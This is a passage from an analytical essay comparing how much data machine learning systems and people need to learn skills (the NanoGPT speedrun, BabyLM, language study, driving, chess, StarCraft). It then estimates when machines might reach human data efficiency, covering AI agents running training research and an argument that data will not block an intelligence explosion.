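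### The NanoGPT speedrun

Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and contestants may change almost anything except the stream of text. According to METR, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds). Wang (2026) reports a time of 77 seconds in June.

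Training time is a poor measure of data efficiency, because contestants can also reduce it by processing each token faster. Q Labs points out that speedruns, unlike its own Slowrun, treat the supply of text as unlimited. The token counts in the next table come from the contest's project page, *Modded-NanoGPT* (Keller Jordan, 2024), and two copies of it. One copy, BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, has the figures for November 2024, and a later copy has those for October 2025.

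| Date | Training time (minutes) | Tokens | Data-efficiency multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 | 10 billion | 1 |
| October 2024 | under 20 | 2.67 billion | 3.7 |
| November 2024 | 7.8 | 1.7 billion | 5.9 |
| February 2025 | 3.0 | 0.73 billion | 14 |
| October 2025 | 2.3 | 0.73 billion | 14 |

Training became 15 times faster by February 2025, almost entirely because the models needed fewer tokens. Over the next eight months, training time fell by another 22%, but the published token count stayed the same.

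*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an essay by a contestant who set many of the later records, roughly estimates that about 9 of the 28 seconds saved came from pure engineering, such as fetching the next batch of text in advance. Several of the changes it classifies as machine learning also made each step faster without teaching the model more. One contestant removed a layer and added training steps to partly compensate, which used more text but saved time.

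The 14-fold multiplier is good evidence that the learner improved, since the contest kept the source of text the same. But it measures progress from a plain GPT-2 recipe, and much of the early work was adopting methods that others had already published. METR splits the total 31-fold speed-up into 6.7-fold from imported ideas, 3.0-fold from adapted ones and only 1.6-fold from ideas invented during the contest. The fall from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion in nine months therefore reflects several years of research. If the baseline represents 2019 methods, the multiplier rose about 1.5-fold a year up to early 2025. Gundlach gets a similar figure for compute, about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026.

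In a July analysis, METR (2026) also mentions a much larger gain of about 700-fold since GPT-2. That figure measures training time on the same hardware and includes gains from faster arithmetic, so it is not a 700-fold saving in text.

Some of the 14-fold saving may come from using larger models. Early rules limited models to 124 million parameters active on each token, but contestants could add tables of extra token embeddings, most of which are inactive on any given token. These inactive parameters may help here as they do in mixtures of experts.

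The gains seem to carry over to somewhat larger models. In a second track, with a baseline of 350 million parameters, training time fell from 5.8 hours to 24.5 minutes by April 2025, which is also a 14-fold improvement, though this track measures time. When Jordan enlarged an October 2024 version to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2 of that size on one benchmark at 2.5 times lower cost than Karpathy's version. The same methods had made training the small model three to four times faster. Jordan expects some of the contest's methods to fail at larger scale. Muon, which the project credits with about 1.5 times better data efficiency, is the clearest example of a method that has been used to train very large models.

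Patel and Han found a much smaller gain from better models on the same text. At a fixed model size, their 3.7-fold reduction in compute would mean a reduction of about 3.7-fold in tokens, compared with 14-fold in the speedrun. The difference is plausible because contestants tuned everything for one small model and one target loss, while Patel and Han mainly tuned the learning rate of recipes that others had designed for larger models. The speedrun shows what intense effort can achieve at small scale, and Patel and Han's figure is probably closer to what an ordinary developer gained from published recipes.

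A newer track of the contest counts training steps instead of minutes and lets contestants change little besides the optimiser, the schedules and the starting values. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks and reduced the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. A 2% reduction after so many experiments suggests that the easy gains from better optimisers are gone, at least at this scale.

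### The BabyLM challenge

The yearly BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, limits training text to amounts a child might encounter. Its main tracks allow either 10 million or 100 million words. Entrants may use the organisers' mixture of speech to children, stories, subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, or choose their own text, so the quality of the text can vary between entries.

GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, learned both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, retrained it as a baseline for the 2025 contest, along with an ordinary GPT-2 model. Comparing these two baselines is fairer than comparing scores from different years, because the organisers had changed the tests. They had also limited training in these tracks to about ten passes through the text, since children don't hear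 the same sentence hundreds of times. The scores below are averages over language tasks.

| Model | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner (best version) | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| 2025 winner for language tasks | 58.3 | 58.4 |

In 2025, scores rose by one point on 10 million words. The winner at that size more often hid the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict, which is a simple way of letting a model's performance determine what it trains on. On 100 million words, the winner was a diffusion model, but no new entry came close to the previous year's winner. Many entrants tried presenting the text in a planned order, such as easy to hard, but changes to the training task or the network's design worked better.

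One disappointing year is weak evidence that progress has stalled, because only four participants entered the 100-million-word track. The gap between GPT-BERT and GPT-2 is more informative. GPT-BERT did better after 10 million words than GPT-2 after 100 million, so it was more than ten times as data-efficient on this score. But the organisers describe their GPT-2 model as naive, and its peak learning rate was 1/140 of GPT-BERT's. If GPT-2 were better tuned, GPT-BERT's advantage would probably be smaller.

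Models that scored higher on language tasks were not always more like people. On a separate measure, which includes how well a model predicts human reading times and the age at which children learn words, the 10-million-word winner scored only 8.4. Ordinary GPT-2 scored 19.8, and a mixture-of-experts entry won the award for this measure with 31.5.

According to BabyLM, the 2026 contest adds a multilingual track in English, Dutch and Chinese and uses cleaned versions of the main datasets. Its scores will therefore also need to be compared with retrained baselines.

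Charpentier and colleagues tried to replace fine-tuning with prompting in their tests and found that models trained on so little text still can't reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt. They cite earlier work in which the parts of a network needed for this kind of learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

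## How much practice adults need

People who compare human and machine learning often count the machine's data carefully but rely on anecdotes for the human figure. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, for example, Patel writes that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and that anyone can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours. Researchers have measured how long several skills take to learn, and the time depends heavily on the target, from about six hours for basic control of a car to an average of about 11,000 hours for a chess master's title.

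### Foreign languages

Some of the best records on adult language learning come from the Foreign Service Institute, a US State Department school that trains diplomats. It publishes the average class time its students needed to reach level 3 on a government scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, a person can take part in professional discussions and read most of a daily newspaper.

The published hours leave out private study. Jackson and Kaplan (2001) write in *Lessons learned from fifty years of theory and practice* that learning a language quickly takes at least four class hours a day, five days a week, plus three or more hours of independent study. The institute's courses run at 25 class hours a week, so three hours of study each weekday adds 60% to class time.

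| Languages | Class hours | Hours including private study |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Italian, Dutch | 600 | 960 |
| French | 750 | 1,200 |
| German, Indonesian, Swahili | 900 | 1,440 |
| Russian, Hindi, Turkish | 1,100 | 1,760 |
| Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 2,200 | 3,520 |

An ordinary adult would probably need more time than these students, who had unusual advantages. Their average age was 41, and they already knew 2.3 foreign languages on average. Jackson and Kaplan's table of hours, which is close to the current one, is for students with very good aptitude for classroom learning, and they recommend classes of no more than six. Even so, only about two thirds of full-time students reached their goals, though most of the others came close. The institute has tried to shorten its courses, without success.

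English speakers need about 1,600 more class hours to learn Chinese than Spanish, which gives a rough measure of how much earlier knowledge helps. Knowing English would explain the whole gap if the two languages were equally hard for someone who knew neither English nor anything like it. That assumption is doubtful, because the Chinese writing system takes a long time to learn whatever one's first language. But Jackson and Kaplan report that similarity to a language the student knows well strongly affects learning time. Knowing a second language helped students learn a related third one only if they had reached level 3 in the second.

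Jackson and Kaplan cite an estimate that young children spend 12,000 to 15,000 hours learning their first language. A diplomat learning Russian needs about an eighth as long, but already knows at least one language and usually ends up less fluent than a native speaker. Jackson and Kaplan attribute adults' speed to having learned how to learn.

### From study hours to words

Nation's *How much input do you need* gives two speeds that can be used to convert study hours into words. Films contain about 83 words a minute, and 150 words a minute is a fairly slow reading speed for a university-level learner with an easy text. A student of Russian who heard the language at film speed for all 1,100 class hours would hear 5.5 million words. Reading at 150 words a minute for the 660 hours of private study would add 5.9 million, for a total of about 11 million. The same calculation gives 6 million words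 for Spanish and 23 million for Chinese.

These totals are probably too high. Classes include grammar explanations, drills and long pauses, and beginners read much more slowly than 150 words a minute. The speeds are also for English, and other languages divide sentences into words differently.

Nation asked how much English a learner must read to meet the 9,000 most common word families often enough to learn them. A word family groups related forms, such as "accident", "accidents" and "accidental". Schmitt, Cobb and colleagues (2015) describe a consensus that learners can follow general written English if they know 98% of its words, which takes 8,000 to 9,000 families. Listening takes 6,000 to 7,000 families.

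Nation counted the words in 25 novels, which total about 3 million words. The rarest 1,000 of the 9,000 word families appeared 12 times each on average, although 195 of them never appeared. If a learner instead reads new text for each successive thousand families, starting with the second thousand, the total is about 11 million words. Reading either amount does not guarantee that the learner will remember the words. In one experiment Nation cites, learners needed at least eight encounters with a word for a 50% chance of remembering it three months later.

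A reasonable estimate for a language of medium difficulty is therefore 3 to 11 million words, or 2 to 6% of the roughly 200 million words a person takes in by age eighteen. Adding these words to the adult's lifetime total lowers the ratio of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens to human words only slightly, from 165,000 to about 156,000. Dividing the training tokens by the words for the new language alone would give a ratio between 3 million and 11 million, but that would compare one skill of an educated adult with everything the model has learned.

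A fairer comparison would use the amount of text an already trained model needs to learn a new language. Longpre and colleagues trained their multilingual models on at least 144 billion tokens of each target language, about 13,000 times the diplomat's 11 million words, but they were not trying to find the minimum. BabyLM's limit of 10 million words is close to the diplomat's total, but its models start untrained. A researcher could get a proper multiplier by training an existing model on 10 million words of a language missing from its training data, then giving it the diplomats' exam.

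### Driving before and after the licence

New drivers learn to steer, brake, turn and keep to their lane in about six hours, according to one of the few studies of the question, cited in *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016). Most authorities require far more practice. As of November 2021, 47 US states set a minimum number of supervised hours, and about half of them required 50, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. The Australian state of Victoria requires 120.

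Teenagers don't always complete the required hours of driving practice. *Outcomes of Variability in Teen Driving Experience and Exposure* (National Academies, 2025) analysed recordings from the cars of 82 learners in Virginia, which requires 45 hours. The half who practised less averaged 17 hours, and the other half averaged 52.7. Patel's figure of 20 hours is therefore realistic for some teenagers before they get a licence.

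Newly licensed drivers are not yet good drivers. Supervised learners crash about as rarely as adults, but their risk jumps once they drive alone. In New Jersey, young drivers had 229 crashes per 10,000 licence holders in their first month, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety.

*Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics* (Foss, Martell and colleagues, 2011) compared monthly crash figures for new drivers in North Carolina, Nova Scotia and Victoria. Crashes fell by 40% within 18 months and by about 60% after three years. In the North Carolina data, which covered 256,975 crashes, some types fell especially quickly, such as crashes while turning left or after running off the road to the right. Rear-end collisions fell more slowly. Many beginners apparently follow too closely or react too late when the car ahead brakes.

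Practice probably doesn't account for the whole decline. Teenagers mature over those three years, and they also change how much they drive, when and with whom. The evidence on practice before the licence is mixed too:

- NHTSA reports that evaluations found no link between the number of hours a state requires and young drivers' fatal crashes. One possible reason is that only 32% of parents in a five-state survey knew the correct number.
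- The Virginia teenagers who had practised more had fewer crashes and near-crashes per hour once they drove alone. They had not been assigned to practise more, so their families may have been more careful in other ways.
- Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, found that applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to take driver training, did better in the licence exam than those aged 18 to 24, who were exempt.

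### Hours at the wheel against Waymo and Tesla

Suppose a new driver covers 10,000 miles a year at an average of 30 miles an hour. After three years, the driver has covered 30,000 miles in 1,000 hours, and the crash rate has fallen by about 60%. The table compares three amounts of human practice with Waymo's 200 million autonomous miles and Tesla's 10 billion supervised miles.

| Human practice | Miles | Waymo's miles as a multiple | Tesla's miles as a multiple |
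|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours, Patel's figure | 600 | 330,000 | 17 million |
| 50 hours, a common legal minimum | 1,500 | 130,000 | 6.7 million |
| 1,000 hours, about three years alone | 30,000 | 6,700 | 330,000 |

Comparing self-driving cars with a driver who has three years' experience, instead of 20 hours, makes the ratio 50 times smaller. This comparison is fairer because no company could sell a car that crashed as often as a teenager in their first month of driving.

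Fleet mileage also overstates how much data driving systems need, because Waymo's cars cover many of those miles carrying paying passengers and Tesla's customers are making their own trips. Baniodeh and colleagues trained Waymo's forecasting networks on 447,000 hours of human driving, which is a better guide to the size of a training set. That is about 22,000 times a learner's 20 hours but only about 450 times an experienced driver's 1,000 hours, though these networks did only part of a driver's job.

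A sixteen-year-old has also spent about 93,000 waking hours learning how objects move, what pedestrians are likely to do and how to steer a bicycle. Patel says that even counting those years, Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as the teenager. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles take about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the teenager's waking life, which is within Patel's range. Waymo's real-world miles take 6.7 million hours, or about 70 times the teenager's waking life, which is well below it.

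Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, and counting 3 billion of them would raise its ratio to about 1,100. Whether to count them is the same question as whether to count an Atari agent's imagined moves as experience. The teenager's total of 93,000 hours is also generous, since most of those hours did not involve roads.

### The shape of the learning curve

Psychologists have long described improvement with practice as a power law. Foss and colleagues treat this as well established, and fitted such a curve to the North Carolina crashes:

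y = 1.224 × x^(−0.273)

Here x is the number of months since the driver got a licence and y is the crash rate, scaled so that the highest monthly rate is 1. Each doubling of x multiplies y by 2^(−0.273), or 0.83, so the rate falls by 17% between months 2 and 4, and by the same percentage between months 6 and 12. For Victoria, the fall per doubling is 19%. The curves account for 91 to 94% of the month-to-month variation.

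The main alternative is an exponential curve, in which errors fall by the same percentage every month instead of with every doubling of practice. A power law can appear in group data even if every individual follows an exponential. Suppose two learners start with the same number of errors, and one's errors halve every month while the other's halve every year. Their average error falls by 28% in the first month but by less than 6% in the thirteenth, because by then the fast learner has almost no errors left. Each learner has improved at a constant rate, but the average shows the slowdown typical of a power law.

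Foss and colleagues' curves average over populations of drivers, so they can't show whether an individual improves along a power law or an exponential. The difference matters most for long practice. If improvement follows a power law, going from three years of experience to six would cut crashes by another 17%. But a driver on an exponential with the same early improvement would reach a personal limit much sooner, and further practice would hardly help.

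Language models also improve along a power law. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, doubling the training text reduces the data term by 22%, slightly more than the 17% fall in crashes. The comparison shows that a learner that starts from a much better position can need little data without having a steep learning curve. It doesn't show that models learn faster than drivers, because the two percentages measure very different things.

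### Chess and the spread between players

Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, asked 104 Argentinian players how many hours a week they had studied and played in each year of their lives. For 34 of them, the researchers could work out how many hours each had put in by the time they reached 2,200 rating points, the level of a master. The average was 11,053 hours, or about ten years at three hours a day.

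The fastest player needed 3,016 hours of practice to become a master and the slowest needed 23,608, almost eight times as many. Some players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters. These figures rely on players' memories, which may exaggerate the spread, but other research also finds large differences. Campitelli and Gobet's later review, *Deliberate practice*, puts the minimum for a master at 3,000 hours of practice aimed at improvement.

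The average of 11,053 hours counts only players who succeeded, so a typical player would need more. Gobet and Campitelli's fitted equation makes this clear:

rating = 946 + 243 × log₁₀(hours of group practice) + 168 if the player has had a coach

The masters had done an average of 6,727 hours of group practice, which includes tournament games and study with other players, by the time they qualified. For a coached player with that much group practice, the equation gives a rating of about 2,044, 156 points short of the title. Because the equation uses a logarithm, ten times as much group practice adds only 243 points.

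Researchers have long disputed how much of expert performance comes from practice. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience* quotes Chase and Simon, who in 1973 called practice "the overriding factor in chess skill." Some later researchers went further and argued that practice alone is enough. According to the magazine The Psychologist, a pooled analysis of six studies with more than 1,000 players found that deliberate practice accounted for 34% of the variance in chess ability, leaving about two thirds unexplained. In one of the six studies, grandmasters' practice ranged from 832 to 24,284 hours.

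Some of the unexplained share must come from players misremembering their practice. Starting age also seems to matter. In Gobet and Campitelli's sample, about one in four players who took up chess seriously by age 12 reached international level, compared with one in 55 of those who started later. Howard (2009) examined players' peak ratings and how many years and games they needed to become grandmasters, and found evidence that underlying talent limits how good a player can get. Thousands of hours of practice therefore seem nearly always necessary but often not sufficient.

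Any comparison between a chess program and a human therefore depends on which human is chosen. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing about 40 million games against itself. If a game takes an hour and all of a master's group practice consists of games, the average master has played about 6,700, and AlphaZero about 6,000 times as many. For the fastest master, with at most 3,016 hours, the ratio is at least 13,000. Both ratios exaggerate AlphaZero's need for data, because it became far stronger than any human player and must have passed master level well before its last game. Human players also learn from coaches and from books that record other people's games, while AlphaZero started with only the rules.

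### StarCraft and unfamiliar video games

DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II by imitating human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Twelve learning programs ran in parallel for 44 days and, judging from their speed, produced an estimated 13,300 years of new play in total. A person can become competitive in well under a year of play, so the usual comparison gives a ratio of AlphaStar's play to a person's of more than 13,000.

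AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, StarCraft's top league, which is a higher standard than becoming competitive. If a person needs as many hours to reach Grandmaster as to become a chess master, 11,053 hours, that is 1.26 years of continuous play, and the ratio is about 10,500. If a person needs only 1,000 hours, the ratio is about 117,000. Neither number is based on measured practice times for StarCraft players, but they show how much the ratio depends on the assumed human practice.

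The total of 13,300 years includes the practice of AlphaStar's opponents, since the twelve programs trained partly against each other. A human player's total leaves out their opponents' practice. Counting only one program's share, about 1,100 years, reduces the ratio from 10,500 to about 900. The 18 years of recorded human games hardly change the ratio.

Human players also start with useful knowledge. They can use a mouse, read a description of what each unit does, and guess that soldiers fight and workers gather resources. AlphaStar got some equivalent knowledge from the games it imitated.

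The anecdotes about fast human learning are most accurate for simple new video games. Players in Dubey and colleagues' study finished an unfamiliar platform game in under two minutes. But they had to finish it only once, which is much easier than winning a chess title or driving safely for three years. A program whose designers built in notions of objects, physics, agents and goals by hand learned simple Atari-style games almost as quickly as people did, which is more evidence that earlier knowledge explains much of people's speed.

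## When machines could match human data efficiency

Any estimate of when machines will learn from as little data as people do depends on the size of the gap and how fast machines' need for data is falling. Researchers know neither number well, and plausible values give answers from about four to eighty years.

### The parity calculation

Suppose a machine needs G times as much data as a person to reach the same skill, and its data efficiency doubles every T years. After t years, the remaining gap is

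G / 2^(t/T)

Parity means a gap of 1, which the machine reaches when 2^(t/T) equals G. Therefore

years to parity = log₂(G) × T

A gap of 10,000 takes 13.3 doublings to close, because 2^13.3 is about 10,000. At one doubling a year, that is 13.3 years.

| Gap | Doublings needed | Years if efficiency doubles every 8 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
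| 10,000 | 13.3 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 26.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 13.3 | 19.9 | 39.9 |

The size of the gap depends on what counts as a person's data:

- A gap of 1,000,000 comes from counting words alone, for a frontier model trained on 200 trillion tokens.
- A gap of 10,000 is the high end of the range for driving in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, which counts a teenager's whole life before the first lesson. It is also fairly close to the 20,000 that would remain for DeepSeek-V4-Pro if an infinitely large network needed an eighth as much text.
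- A gap of 100 requires counting sensory input too. If a person takes in 200 billion tokens' worth, that is a hundredth of the 20 trillion tokens at the low end for frontier models. Waymo's real-world driving hours are also only about 70 times a sixteen-year-old's waking life.

The doubling times also come from different sources. Eight months is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed to train a language model halved every 8.4 months. The need for data would fall that fast only if nearly all of the saving came from using less text. A rate based on money is even less suitable. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, calculates that the cost of training GPT-2 has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, but part of that drop comes from cheaper chips.

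A doubling time of 12 months is within the range Dorner found for Atari. A doubling time of 24 months is slightly slower than in the NanoGPT speedrun, where token savings of about 1.5-fold a year double efficiency roughly every 20 months. Patel and Han's comparison of old and new model recipes on the same text implies much slower growth, about 12% a year. At that rate, efficiency would double every six years, and a 10,000-fold gap would take about 80 years to close.

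An error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the gap. A gap ten times larger than expected adds 3.3 doublings before parity, while a doubling time three times longer than expected triples every figure in the table.

The token counts for the model and the person must also be for the same level of skill. Developers often use a more efficient method to train a better model on even more text, so the ratio of a model's tokens to a person's can grow while data efficiency improves.

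### A check on Atari

Atari games offer a rough test of the calculation. In 2015, DQN used about 500 times as much play as the human tester to reach a roughly similar average score. Closing that gap takes nine doublings of data efficiency. At Dorner's rates of 10 to 18 months per doubling, parity would come between 2022 and 2028. EfficientZero reached it in late 2021, slightly ahead of the fastest projection.

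EfficientZero matched the human tester on average but still scored lower in 12 of the 26 games. A language model could likewise match people's data efficiency on average while remaining far behind them at particular skills.

### Why progress may not stay regular

The NanoGPT Slowrun shows that a short trend can mislead. The table combines dated records from Q Labs with the June result from Mandal and colleagues. Every loss is compared with the same nanochat curve, and the multipliers for March and April are interpolated. Compute is the listed time multiplied by the number of eight-chip machines.

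| Date in 2026 | Loss | Multiplier | Machine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | 3.402 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 19 March | 3.045 | about 10 | 88 |
| 23 April | 3.001 | about 12 | 272 |
| June | 2.987 | 12.9 | not listed |

In the first three weeks, the multiplier doubled about every 15 days. From then until June, its growth slowed to a rate that would double it about every eight months. In early December, the June figure was still the highest documented.

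The early gains came largely from methods that researchers already knew. On the contest's second day, averaging eight models instead of using one cut the loss from 3.402 to 3.264. Contestants could refine ensembling after that, but the gain from first adopting it was available only once. Even a modest slowdown has a large effect over many doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, a 10,000-fold gap takes about 25 years to close instead of 13.

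A change of baseline can exaggerate the trend further. Comparing Q Labs' original multiplier of 2.4 with the later figure of 10 suggests a fourfold improvement in three weeks, but the nanochat curve shows only a 2.6-fold improvement.

Compute is a more serious limit. The contest also has a track that limits training to one hour on a single machine. By 26 April, the record there was a loss of 3.195, or a multiplier of roughly 6.5. The unlimited record, set three days earlier, used about 280 times as much compute but was not quite twice as data-efficient. Three more doublings would bring the multiplier to about 100. If each required another 280-fold increase in compute, all three would require more than 20 million times as much. The unlimited record cost about $4,200 at the contest's prices, so matching a small model trained on 10 billion tokens with a hundredth of the data would cost more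 than $80 billion.

Nobody would pursue the saving that way, and better methods can replace some of the compute. Contestants in the one-hour track raised their multiplier from 3.9 to about 6.5 in two months with hardly any more training time. But a forecast that includes records from the unlimited track has to account for the growing amount of compute each improvement takes.

Repetition also works less well on some kinds of data. Chai and Xiong gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter and trained it for up to 12 epochs. Twelve epochs gave a lower loss than one on web text but a much higher loss than one on code, where about three epochs worked best. A multiplier measured on web text may therefore greatly overstate how much data the same recipe would save on code.

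Lower loss doesn't improve all skills equally, either. Mandal and colleagues' larger run raised the multiplier for loss slightly. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the multiplier fell from 17.0 to 14.7, while on the science questions in SciQ it rose from 18.8 to 19.9. These differences are within the margin of error and would shift a parity date by only a few months. Skills that small models barely have, such as learning a new task from examples in a prompt, are the larger source of uncertainty. Savings measured on next-token prediction are weak evidence of how fast the gap on these skills is closing.

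Finally, progress may come in jumps. If Byrnes is right that the brain uses a much better learning algorithm that nobody has discovered, the rate at which existing methods improve is a poor guide to when someone will find it. Suppose the chance of discovery is 5% a year. The median wait is then 13.5 years, close to the middle value in the parity table, but the range is much wider. There is a 23% chance that the discovery takes less than five years and a 36% chance that it takes more than twenty.

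### Published forecasts

Dated forecasts of data efficiency are rare, and those that exist have not done well. In March 2026, Q Labs said that a hundredfold saving might be feasible by the end of the year. It announced a multiplier of 10 on 19 March, so reaching 100 by 31 December would have taken one doubling every 2.8 months. The best documented figure in early December is 12.9. Contestants would need a further 7.8-fold improvement in less than four weeks, and they will almost certainly fall far short.

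The 2021 prediction that another agent would soon surpass EfficientZero also failed. Both forecasts came shortly after a large improvement, when a trend looks steepest.

Other statements are too vague to score. In an essay that seems to date from late 2024, Gu hoped for "major strides in the coming year" in learning from less data. Kim and colleagues' fivefold gain in data efficiency on 200 million tokens, published in 2025, might count, but Gu gave no number to check it against. Patel gives no date for parity. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, partly because their work often involves problems far from a model's training data.

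### AI systems that run training research

All these extrapolations could be wrong if AI systems speed up the research. Patel describes the leading developers' plan as automating AI research first, then having the automated researchers solve data efficiency. He asks whether systems that learn so inefficiently can solve the problems that remain. They don't need to learn efficiently themselves, since a researcher can test a learning method without using it to think. But they may need a search that uses a lot of compute, and they have to recognise promising ideas.

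The NanoGPT optimiser track is a useful test because fewer training steps there generally mean fewer tokens. In Prime Intellect's May 2026 experiment, two AI agents cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. The agents were good at tuning and combining methods people had published, but neither could improve on the baseline when Prime Intellect required every idea to be new.

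Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a larger follow-up, tested 18 models in 153 attempts without internet access, starting from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. By then, the claimed human record had fallen to 2,600 steps, so optimisers still had room to improve after May. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. It reached 2,726 steps in under nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. GPT-5.5, which powered one of the May agents, closed 8%.

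None of the models produced a fundamentally new method. Most of them found similar ideas, and the strongest did better because they ran better experiments. They repeated borderline results before rejecting an idea, and they retested old failures after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that were harmful individually but helped together.

The improvement from one model to the next is impressively rapid, but the token savings are small. Going from 3,290 steps to 2,600 is a 1.27-fold saving. Closing a 10,000-fold gap would take about 39 compounding improvements of that size.

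Results are similar in the main NanoGPT speedrun, where METR found that AI agents had contributed to four records by April 2026. METR judged none of the contributions deep, though four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. One agent discovered that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. METR also warns that gains on a small model may not carry over to frontier training. In July, METR described agents as better than people on small research budgets but worse on large ones, because returns on extra spending diminish sooner for agents.

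*TasteVal* (2026) is the strongest evidence that this could change quickly. It compared how well models and human experts choose experiments on AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). That multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025.

When *TasteVal* substituted this trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that better choice of experiments would be enough to set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. *TasteVal* calls the substitution naive, and it uses tasks chosen for quick, easily checked results. Small training runs on a fixed text give such results, but testing whether a new method still saves data on trillions of tokens is slow and expensive.

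Other tests of research judgement are less encouraging. *rTaste* (2026) examined the small experiments that models proposed after reading a recent paper. Most were sound, but few opened a new direction. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among people and 50% from guessing. If human-level data efficiency requires an unfamiliar kind of learning algorithm, such judgement may matter more than efficient tuning.

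Even moderate acceleration in research would bring parity much sooner. If data efficiency now doubles once a year and the speed of research doubles every three years, a 10,000-fold gap would close in about 6 years instead of 13. Companies are trying to achieve this kind of acceleration. Dean (2026), in *Our Seed Round*, reports that the start-up Discovery Loop has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on its models, infrastructure and other problems, but gives no figure for data efficiency.

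### Forethought's case that data will not stop progress

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and improve AI software faster and faster while the supply of chips grows slowly. A common objection is that automating the economy would require millions of examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought replies that these systems could first design a learning algorithm as data-efficient as a person's. After that, 1,000 people in each job recording their work for four months would supply about 300 years of experience.

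The essay suggests four ways to reach human data efficiency: better algorithms for training from scratch, better learning from material in the prompt, synthetic data, and an entirely new approach to machine learning. Researchers would develop these on digital tasks, but Forethought argues that they could still work for messy real work because learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks do. The algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Developers could also test for transfer by developing a method on code and mathematics, then trying it on accounting software or a complicated video game.

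This is a good argument about transfer between subjects, but transfer between scales is a separate problem. A method that saves data on 100 million tokens may save little on 10 trillion. Forethought acknowledges a related risk, which is that some algorithmic advances work better with more compute. If those advances account for much of past progress, software might improve only half as fast when compute is fixed. Forethought treats this as a compute bottleneck, not a data bottleneck, but says it could very plausibly prevent the explosion.

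Forethought also expects two problems with data to slow progress:

- AI systems will probably first match human researchers by relying on a huge amount of human writing about current methods. Once they invent new methods, no such library will exist, and they may fall below human level at using their own inventions. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. Developers could pay it by generating many varied examples of each new method, or by making the systems learn more from fewer examples.
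- Developers now improve training data mostly by filtering human text and paying experts. Once models surpass those experts, someone has to create better material than any that exists. AI systems could do so by thinking for longer about each example or by setting themselves hard problems with answers they can check.

Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. It expects AI systems to be at least as data-efficient as people by the time the explosion ends, and guesses that they would automate most work in competitive industries within another year.

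The weakest step is how much data efficiency the explosion would produce. Forethought's forecasts extend past progress in software, but Forethought accepts that much of that progress may have come from better training text, and that it's unclear how much more data-efficient language-model training has become. If an explosion compressed ten years of progress into one, a rate of 12% a year would make learners only about 3 times as data-efficient. In Ho and colleagues' central estimates, the value of each training token grew 2.5-fold a year, slightly less than the 2.7-fold yearly fall in required compute. At 2.5-fold a year, learners would become about 9,500 times as efficient, enough to close a 100-fold gap and almost close a 10,000-fold gap, but not a 1,000,000-fold one. If the slower rate is right, Forethought's conclusion depends on the other three routes.

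### Whether human-like efficiency is the right target

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open models, thinks the field pays too much attention to data efficiency. He compares this to building a career around fixing weaknesses instead of using strengths. The human brain proves that efficient learning is possible, but not that it would make the most interesting or useful AI. He suggests that matching the brain's efficiency might take $100 trillion of research on chips and methods, while existing technology can already transform the economy.

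The $100 trillion figure is a guess, but Lambert's point about incentives affects the forecast. Patel himself notes that a developer can spread the cost of teaching a model one skill over billions of uses. As long as that is profitable, companies have more reason to collect data for common tasks than to look for a learner that needs less data. Data efficiency could then improve slowly even if faster progress were possible.

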